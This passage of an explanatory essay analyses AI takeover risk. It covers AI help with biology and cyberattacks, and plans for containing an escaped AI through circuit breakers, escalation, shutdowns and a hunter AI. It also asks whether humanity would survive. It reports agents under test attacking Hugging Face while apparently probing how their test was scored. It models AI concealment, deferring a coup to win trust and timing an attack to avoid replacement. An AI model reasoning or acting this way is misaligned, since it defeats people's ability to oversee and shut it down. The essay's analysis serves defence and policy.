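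Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the researchers found no significant benefit on their main measure. With only nine successes, however, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit. Among AI users, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

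Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong details on the task that involved analysing genetic sequences.

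Models do much better on written tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says they have far surpassed PhD-level experts at answering biology questions, but cautions that knowledge alone doesn't match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. The gap between the tests and the trial fits Davidson's point that physical work takes time, even for an attacker with expert knowledge. Physical work also slows defenders, who must manufacture the vaccines and install the lamps.

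The trial can't show that a future AI would fail. It used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A misaligned AI might also hire experienced scientists, or use robots as Consensus-1 does. The result is most relevant to a period when AI has expert knowledge but still depends on unskilled people to carry out its instructions.

### AI against computer networks

Attackers have made much clearer progress in computer security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model tried to break into a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

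Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May one model had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended companies, and concluded only that it could attack small, poorly defended ones once it had access to their networks. OpenAI's agents did, however, break into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, that July. The results fit Buterin's short-term forecast that AI will find many holes in existing software, but they don't test his long-term claim that defenders will eventually close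 the holes that matter.

Defenders can use the same models. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched to give major technology, security and financial companies early access to Mythos Preview, a model it held back from the public. The Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses in their own cloud systems.

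Early access to an AI that finds software flaws gives defenders a head start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a programmer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A better measure of success than the number of flaws found is therefore how long they stay unpatched at hospitals and power companies, which usually update their systems much more slowly than software firms do.

The head start is also getting shorter. AISI found in 2026 that a leading open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Meanwhile, the closed models keep improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months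 since late 2024, and says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. At that rate, a gap of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the open model can.

Buterin wants powerful AI to spread so that no single system gets far ahead and everyone can defend themselves, and Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models carries risks. But when models spread faster, hospitals have less time to fix their software before criminals get the same tools. Wide access therefore makes defence more likely to hold against a single dominant AI but less likely to hold against many human attackers, at least until defenders catch up.

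### Persuasion, and defences that nobody builds

A takeover like the one in *AI 2027* doesn't need superhuman persuasion. *AI 2027* says its story would still make sense if the AI system Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. There is already fairly good evidence that AI can reach this lower standard. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people in experiments.

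Buterin's loyal assistants seem well suited to scams and false rumours, where there is a suspicious message to flag. They would have a harder time with Agent-5, which gives mostly excellent advice but deceives by playing things down. An assistant would have to notice that an official was hearing too few arguments for caution. Kokotajlo also doubts that officials would have an assistant good enough to do this. In his scenario, OpenBrain has no trustworthy rival close behind it, and he thinks American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't rely on a Chinese product. Officials could reduce the danger by consulting AIs from several companies, as Buterin says many already do, but this fails if all the AIs share the same flaw or the companies have merged.

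Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that defences tend not to arrive in time even when they are possible. He noted that some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of these beliefs. Buterin made a similar complaint about biology in 2024, saying that everyone agreed in theory on cleaning indoor air but that he saw little effort to do it. DNA screening also has gaps, as Gandhi and colleagues found in Australia.

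Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and software for screening DNA orders already exist, so none of these measures depends on a superintelligence inventing it.

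## Whether control could be regained after an AI had escaped it

Air filters and patched software help stop attacks from succeeding, but if an AI is already operating outside anyone's control, people may still be able to shut it down. Few researchers have worked out how. Gruetzemacher thinks this is partly because many assume that nobody could manage such an incident. His May 2026 framework is an attempt to plan for one.

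After a loss of control, regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible, and Gruetzemacher treats these as separate problems. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need emergency plans for stopping the AI and repairing the damage. Those plans are no use if regaining control would be impossible, so only changes made beforehand can help. Such changes are meant to make regaining control possible, even if it remains extremely costly.

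Whether people can stop an escaped AI depends on what they have built as well as on the AI. An AI that runs power stations might be impossible to stop if the stations obey only software, but possible to stop, though with heavy losses, if engineers can shut them down by hand. This directly challenges the view that preparation can't affect the outcome once a hostile AI exists.

Regaining control takes more than a working switch, and a simple product, which isn't part of Gruetzemacher's framework, helps to keep track of what else it takes:

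chance of regaining control = chance of noticing in time × chance that leaders then act × chance that their measures then work

If people have a 50% chance of noticing the escape in time, a 50% chance of then deciding to act soon enough, and a 50% chance of the shutdown then working, they regain control about one time in eight. A perfect shutdown system would raise that only to one in four, because people would still notice too late or hesitate too long in the other cases.

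### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Containment measures deny the AI some of this infrastructure. Since people rely on it too, he sorts the measures into three classes by how much of it they disrupt.

| Class | Disruption | If the AI resists | If the cause is accidental |
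|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little, and at most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Serious restrictions | Dividing or closing networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

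He suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens to do roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would.

Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which are automatic and easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they leave their safe range. If thousands of AI agents were reacting to one another faster than people could follow, disconnecting them might end the problem. A breaker should also fail safe, so that damaging it disconnects the systems it guards.

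In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects such accidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Most of the accidents Jackson expects would be far too small to threaten humanity, so breakers would mainly save money and prevent ordinary harm. Breakers would also do little about a gradual growth in dependence on AI, which may never involve a change sudden enough to trip them.

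An AI that resists will adapt to whatever people do, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead, an idea from nuclear strategy. Officials take increasingly severe steps, each needing authorisation from a higher level, and keep each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. Governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but escalation needs legal powers and plans at the level of national security.

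He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. But he makes an exception for an AI that might leave people unable to give orders, where a breaker with an extreme threshold could be useful. Such a device seems hard to test, and an AI might be able to set it off on purpose.

How much escalation is needed depends on the AI's capability and on how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. The best opportunity to regain control comes just after a capable AI escapes, while it still relies on a few computers that people can identify. A large population of individually weaker copies could be harder to remove. The worst case is a capable AI that is already embedded everywhere and has prepared for the countermeasures.

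Containment also leaves the AI in existence. Dormant copies might start running again once the networks came back, and by then the AI would know more about how people respond. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, "threat neutralization", in which people remove the AI before they lift the restrictions. The only nearly certain methods he offers are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers. The emergency could thus last much longer than it takes to switch things off.

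### Physical limits on a superintelligence

Gruetzemacher links resilience to existential risk in two ways, the more direct of which is keeping physical means of shutdown that software can't override. In one of his examples, robots stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their permission to run, and the hardware enforces this. In another, every large power system has a manual shutdown that a cyberattack can't bypass, and restarting the system requires two people to prove their identity on site. He presents these as rough examples for experts to improve. Drawing up a full list of such requirements would take a lot of money and expertise, and he isn't sure any organisation could do it.

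Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research institute, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. They propose building defences on those limits, as security engineers already do against human attackers. They call this a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

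In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a secret message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt codes that a quantum computer couldn't break. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused.

Suppose the message is the digit 7 and the key is 5. Alice adds them, drops the tens digit and sends 2. If AIvan intercepts the 2, the message could still be any digit from 0 to 9, because each one has a key that would have produced a 2, and all the keys were equally likely. Being cleverer wouldn't help AIvan, because the 2 contains no information about the message.

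AIvan could still talk Bob into revealing the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They recommend requiring several people to approve anything important. If an AI independently had a 20% chance of persuading each of three keyholders, it would persuade all three 0.8% of the time. If an argument or threat that worked on one always worked on the others, the figure would stay at 20%. The keyholders therefore need to be different from one another and able to check claims without relying on the AI.

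*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports hardening but argues that RAND's safeguards are too weak. Human attackers have already beaten several of them. For example, disconnecting machines from the internet didn't keep out the Stuxnet worm. RAND also wants defenders to re-evaluate their security repeatedly, but this could take years, and a fast-improving AI wouldn't leave that much time. An AI also might not need any secrets to take control. It could frighten people into submission by killing 1% of the world's population with weapons, poisoned water, hacked cars or a method based on undiscovered science.

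The commentary is right that the secret code in the Alice and Bob example protects much less than a society would need to protect. An AI that can't read one message can look for another target. A manual switch at a power station is more useful than a secret code because it cuts off power, which the AI needs wherever it attacks. The switch works only while the AI has no other source of power and the people in charge of it are willing to use it. Gruetzemacher would add rules to monitor equipment for bioengineering and other technologies that appear in many takeover scenarios, though he expects these rules to be harder to pass.

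The commentary also points out that defences at the point of attack, unlike alignment, work against anybody's AI. This includes an AI that a rogue state has aimed at its enemies or one that somebody has downloaded and modified.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's other link is less direct. A leader who expects a shutdown to kill millions may refuse to order it, or wait until it is too late. The leader would be more likely to act if society could get through the shutdown with manageable harm. Backup power and food reserves could therefore reduce existential risk from AI without affecting the AI itself.

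Food is his main example. He cites *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), in which Jehn and co-authors modelled how global shocks would affect the food supply, including a worldwide loss of infrastructure that a cyberattack could cause. Gruetzemacher takes the results as evidence that food supply chains are fragile. A deliberate Class 1 or 2 shutdown could do similar damage, because farms, shops and shipping companies depend on digital systems to order and move food. He thinks losing these systems for only a few days could cause severe shortages.

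Cutting the power would be worse. It would stop life-support equipment and disrupt supplies of water, medicine and food. Gruetzemacher thinks this disruption could affect billions of people. Losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in a cold country in midwinter. Preparation would require spare generating capacity, reserves of food and medicine, and institutions that could keep governing without their usual networks. Two weeks of reserves would not be enough, however, if it took two months to be confident that the AI had gone.

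The effect on a leader's decision can be put roughly in numbers. Counting only deaths, a shutdown is worth ordering when:

chance that the threat is real × chance that the shutdown works × deaths it would prevent > deaths it would cause

Suppose the AI would kill all 8 billion people and a shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the shutdown would kill 1 billion people in an unprepared world, leaders should order it once they think there is a 25% chance that the threat is real. If preparation cut those deaths to 100 million, they should order it at 2.5%. This calculation slightly overstates the deaths added by the shutdown, since some of those people would have died in the takeover anyway. Leaders who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent should order the shutdown at even lower probabilities.

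A prepared society could therefore act much earlier, on weaker evidence. But at a threshold of 2.5%, about 39 in 40 shutdowns ordered on the minimum evidence would be false alarms, each killing 100 million people. This is probably why Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone uses Class 2 measures, though he admits that people may not be able to reach it quickly. The link between preparation and earlier action is more convincing for Class 1 measures, such as closing part of a network, because preparation could make the harm small enough for leaders to accept a few mistakes.

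Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control over AI and recovery from a disaster. For example, engineers who cut the power to stop an AI also cut it to the laboratories, hospitals and government offices that would organise the recovery. Reserves that don't depend on the grid are therefore more useful in this kind of emergency than in an ordinary one.

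The record so far only partly supports Gruetzemacher's view that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI down. He reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Few politicians would object to a food reserve in principle, but they may still not pay for one. He also doubts that American plans for keeping the government running would hold up. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in three rounds of questions in early 2025. They were pessimistic about whether most were feasible or even desirable, and grew more so over the three rounds.

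### RAND's verdict on the last resorts

Any estimate of the chance that a shutdown would work is hardest to defend once the AI has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice in that situation. Gruetzemacher's framework isn't an independent check on the paper, because he reviewed it before publication and builds on RAND's work.

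One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a building with metal siding and no windows can cut it tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the power grid around it failed. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. The attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting it.

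Shutting down the internet might stop an AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies, but the internet has very few central points of failure. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Stopping the main networks from directing traffic would require control over nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier, since American organisations run nine of its 12 central operators. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could probably do without it.
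- Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Hitting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some of the undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

Any of these would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without using the internet to organise themselves, while hospitals, banks and traffic systems struggled.

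The remaining option is to use other AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that break into computers, copy themselves and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to keep modifying themselves to compete with it. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A tightly controlled hunter might be too restricted to beat an unrestricted opponent, but removing its restrictions might create a new problem. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue would have to steal what it used. Gruetzemacher expects these tools to be more useful for removing an AI after containment, because they don't immediately cut off what it depends on.

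Vermeer finds that existing technical tools, even in combination, are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and he concludes that preventing this situation is paramount. His finding seriously weakens any plan that relies on regaining control at the last minute. It weakens Gruetzemacher's proposal less, because Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre and assumed that nobody had rebuilt infrastructure in advance to make it easier to switch off. He himself says that disconnecting the internet quickly would require restructuring it first.

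### Whether an AI would be deterred

Gruetzemacher also claims that both kinds of resilience would deter an AI from trying to take over. Physical safeguards would make its plans harder to carry out and less likely to succeed, and people could credibly threaten a shutdown if they could survive it. Deterrence would work only on an AI that plans and weighs risks, so it wouldn't prevent accidents.

An AI that decides not to attack today may wait for a better opportunity. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success if it attacks now. If it waits, its chance of success rises to 60%, but there is a 50% chance that its developers replace it first. Waiting therefore gives it only a 30% chance overall, so it attacks now. If better safeguards cut its immediate chance to 10%, it waits instead and behaves well in the meantime. The safeguards prevent an immediate attack, but they reduce the overall chance of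 a takeover only from 40% to 30%.

Deterrence of this kind gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time. If the developers become much more likely to find and replace the AI, so that it has only a 10% chance of lasting until it is stronger, its overall chance of success from waiting falls to just 6%. The AI would then do better to attack at once, with a 10% chance of success. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon might take significant risks. If people were ready for an early attack that would probably fail, it would still be much better for them than a later one that was likely to succeed.

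*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes another reason an AI might act early. An AI that might otherwise have built a more powerful successor may fear that the successor won't share its goals, and could decide that escaping is safer than staying. Both waiting and acting are risky for such an AI, and better safeguards might make it either more or less likely to act early.

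In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 puts off its coup and uses the delay to win people's trust until they no longer want to switch it off. The threat of a shutdown deters it from using force but encourages concealment. Safeguards will only postpone the danger unless they stay in place when an AI appears trustworthy and people keep checking whether it is.

### Noticing in time

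Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework, although he accepts that it is crucial and that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. He expects that, unless regulation changes this, only AI developers are likely to catch a resisting AI before it gets beyond Class 0 measures. Developers therefore need their own plans for reporting and stopping worrying behaviour.

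An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long detection can take. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. This was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

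METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, and said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Nobody had to close a national network or cut off a city's power, so the response stayed at or near Class 0 in Gruetzemacher's terms.

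The incident is poor evidence that people could contain a much stronger AI. The company that owned the agents could stop them once it knew what they were doing, and they don't appear to have been trying to take power or survive a shutdown. A system that had spread to other people's computers and planned for being discovered would leave its developer with far fewer options.

The incident is better evidence that detection is a problem. Hugging Face noticed something wrong within days, but linking the attack to its source took longer, even though the source was a leading AI company with strong reasons to want to know. An AI that took more care to hide could expect to stay hidden for more than nine days. But companies and governments now know to look for this kind of attack, so the next investigation may be quicker.

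### Acting across borders

An AI that has copied itself to computers in many countries can survive a shutdown in one of them. Gruetzemacher accepts that no single nation could manage such an incident without help, unless it was prepared to violate other countries' sovereignty. Many of the precautions also depend on other countries. If only one country's power stations had manual shutdowns, an AI could use power stations in neighbouring countries.

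Force is a poor substitute for another government's agreement to shut down an escaped AI. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* examines a proposal that rival powers deter one another from racing ahead by threatening each other's AI projects. It argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither side would be likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A government that wanted to destroy an escaped AI on foreign soil would face much the same obstacles, and might have only days to decide.

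RAND has begun to study how governments would handle the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) proposes a framework that emphasises coordination among the many organisations involved.

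Vermeer thinks that planning with other countries before a crisis could matter more than any of the weapons he examined. With agreements already in place, each country could quickly shut down its own affected data centres and networks. This would do much less damage than one government trying to shut down data centres and networks worldwide, and would be more likely to stop the AI.

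## Whether people would survive an AI catastrophe and could rebuild

If nobody stops an escaped AI in time, humanity's future may depend on the survivors, whose prospects depend largely on whether the AI is still operating. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen leaves no hostile AI behind, and an AI that attacked too early might soon break down. In both cases, the survivors would face hunger, cold and disease, much as they would after a nuclear war. If the AI kept running, they would also have to live alongside it.

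Studies of survival after a collapse usually assume that nothing is hunting the survivors or taking their land. Their results are useful evidence about catastrophes that end with the AI gone, but they can't show that people would survive a lasting AI takeover.

### How few survivors would be too few

Luisa Rodriguez examined in 2020 whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power and government, produce little or nothing for over six months. She considered three catastrophes:

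| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage, a worse nuclear winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, since four billion people would still have roads and power lines. Some experts disagree because modern industries depend on goods from all over the world. If civilisation did collapse everywhere, she expects several billion people to live at first on the food in shops and warehouses. After a violent struggle over these supplies, what remained might feed a smaller number for one to ten years. During this "grace period", survivors could learn to farm and hunt, and she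 expects tens of millions to survive that way.

People lived without power stations for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that survivors could too, but well-equipped European explorers often died in places where local people were thriving. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died after becoming stranded in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez answers that between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and tools they need.

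A nuclear winter would make farming much harder. Survivors might have to live for up to a decade on stored food, fishing and crops grown by methods that don't need warm weather. She guesses that in the 90% case, between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive this way.

Her optimism depends heavily on the survivors being scattered. A drought or an outbreak may finish off one group while others far away are unaffected. Suppose 8 million people survive in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each group:

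| People per group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The larger groups do worse here only because there are fewer of them and the calculation gives every group the same 99% chance of failing. Rodriguez finds that figure implausible for a group of 100,000, let alone a million.

She puts the minimum population needed to repopulate the Earth at between 100 and 1,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, since failed harvests and natural disasters could easily wipe out so few people. The catastrophe would thus have to kill at least 99.999% of humanity to reach that point.

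Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent only five to ten hours on how people would survive without critical systems in the first few years, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. One of her main worries is that she has underestimated the shocks survivors would face. Another is that small groups might avoid one another for fear of disease until each was too small to survive. She also doesn't consider a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation, either of which could lead to extinction much later.

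### From staying alive to rebuilding

Humanity could survive in a few thousand fishing villages without ever rebuilding a civilisation that can control its own future. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it would probably develop it again. Industrialisation began only once, so its return is harder to predict.

Whether survivors could rebuild depends heavily on how many there are. The economist Robin Hanson argues that 100 people couldn't support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. They might have to hunt and gather until their numbers grew enough for them to farm and eventually return to industry. Machines from the old world would break down, and many of its books would be of little practical use.

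Hundreds of millions of survivors would be much better placed to rebuild. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, points out that most potentially survivable disasters would leave houses, farms, mines and grain stores standing, although power stations and factories might stop working. People could copy old machines and reuse their metal, even if the coal and oil that are easiest to extract had gone. This is a good reason to expect survivors to rebuild industry faster than humanity first developed it, provided they keep enough skills to use what they find. If they recovered fully, they would also face the dangers of developing AI again.

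### What an AI would need to kill everyone

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by Michael Vermeer. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

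Nuclear weapons seemed the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, it couldn't target everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. An AI might start a nuclear war by deceiving officials or taking control of the weapons, but the researchers found no plausible way for that war to cause extinction.

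Vermeer's team found pathogens more worrying. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. An AI would need human helpers or capable robots to produce and spread the pathogens. It would then have to infect communities that had cut themselves off, or kill them some other way. The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

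The climate scenario involves gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production on this scale and hide it from international monitoring. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers called this a true extinction threat but weren't sure how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

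Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to conceal its actions and persuade people to help, and a way to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks extinction would be immensely hard to achieve and wouldn't happen by accident, but he accepts that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

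The requirement that the AI keep operating seems too strict for the climate scenario, because gases already in the air would go on heating the Earth even if the AI broke down. Survivors of a war or pandemic could hope to rebuild once the AI was gone, but people could not rebuild on an uninhabitable planet.

An AI could also combine methods. According to the study, as reported by The Sociable, a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A population reduced this far would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The difficulty of killing everyone with one weapon is therefore less reassuring than it seems, though an AI that combined methods would have more to organise and more chances to be caught.

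Some forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also argued that killing nearly everyone would be very hard. The tournament's 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about existential risk.

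The forecasters' records therefore give little reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists about extinction, so the optimists' argument has to be judged on its merits. It is convincing about a single outbreak or war, because people live in too many places, under too many different conditions, for most weapons to reach all of them. It is less convincing about an AI that remains in control afterwards, because the AI could reach the survivors over time.

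### When the AI is still there

The Existential Risk Observatory made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI might likewise take control through a show of strength, helped by propaganda and hired workers, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

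This is a strong objection to the argument that existential risk is low because immediate extinction would be difficult to cause. It does not change RAND's weapons calculations, and a commenter on the essay noted that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. The Dutch example is also an imperfect comparison, because people who expected an AI to exterminate them would have less reason to surrender than people facing occupation. But the Netherlands had allies abroad who eventually helped to free it, and people defeated by an AI that controlled the whole world would have none.

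Lasting control also weakens several of RAND's requirements. An AI that already ran the chemical industry wouldn't need to hide its factories from inspectors or persuade anyone to help. It could spend decades searching for remote communities. Rodriguez's calculation would then no longer apply, because her scattered groups would all face the same enemy. If there were a 30% chance that the AI eventually found and killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 30%, whether there were eight groups or 800.

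Even an AI with no interest in killing people might make the Earth unlivable by expanding its industry. Survivors who posed no threat to it would still need clean water, land and a tolerable climate. Waste heat alone could become a problem. People use roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an AI's reactors released a tenth as much heat as that sunlight, basic physics suggests the Earth would warm by roughly 6 to 7°C, before counting effects such as melting ice. An industry that started at today's power use and doubled it every year would reach this point in a little over nine years.

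Nobody knows whether an AI would expand this far on Earth. It might build in space instead, or leave people some land because it would give up very little by doing so. But it would leave them land only if it cared at least slightly about people, or had made a bargain that it still had reason to keep. Hiding from the AI wouldn't help if the danger came from the climate.

RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional therefore applies to a world where people can still notice and stop a dangerous project. If an AI has taken away their ability to do so, extinction could be a side effect of the AI pursuing another goal.

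People might also survive under an AI's rule but remain permanently disempowered, which would still be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that avoiding one existential outcome doesn't show that people have avoided the others. So evidence that humans are hard to exterminate is much weaker evidence that they would keep control of their future.

### An AI's dependence on human industry

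An AI that wrecked the world economy might also destroy itself. It would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people currently supply nearly all of these. The Sociable quotes RAND's researchers as saying that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people.

The AI would have a grace period too. It could use stored fuel and take parts from idle machines, much as survivors could live on tinned food. Suppose a fifth of its computers failed each year and it couldn't replace any of them. About half would still work after three years and about a tenth after ten, assuming it had enough power to run them. To last longer, it would have to restore the supply of everything it was using up before its reserves ran out.

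This makes an early attack dangerous for the AI, but only until robots can run the supply chain. They would have to mine and refine materials, make chips, generate power, transport goods and repair one another. Even if robots could make 990 of 1,000 essential components, the whole system might fail when the ten that still had to be made by people ran out. An AI that had stockpiled those parts, or kept some workers alive, could have time to automate their production.

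Robots may become common before they can do all the work that AI needs people for. RAND researchers have warned that a single software update could put millions of widely used robots under the control of hostile AI. Those robots could guard power stations or attack people long before they could build a chip factory, so the number of robots is a poor measure of whether AI can do without people.

A careful AI that depended on human workers would wait to attack until it no longer needed them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 releases its pathogens only after AI-run industry has been producing robots in enormous numbers. This dependence would give people more time, but it wouldn't make the AI safe. It could also give the AI a reason to keep useful workers alive while taking away their power.

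The protection can fail even before robots run the supply chain. An AI might overestimate what its machines can do, or pursue a goal that doesn't require its own survival. A person who used AI to cause mass death might not care whether the computers kept running. Enormous numbers of people could die, but any survivors would have a chance to rebuild without an AI in charge if they could survive the damage left behind.

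### What refuges can and cannot do

A refuge is a place stocked and isolated so that some people can survive a global catastrophe. In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, Jebari argues for underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and permanently occupied. He borrows the idea from safety engineering, where barriers between parts of a system stop one failure from destroying the whole. Barriers can be useful even against failures that engineers didn't predict, and Jebari argues that refuges could likewise protect humanity from disasters nobody has foreseen.

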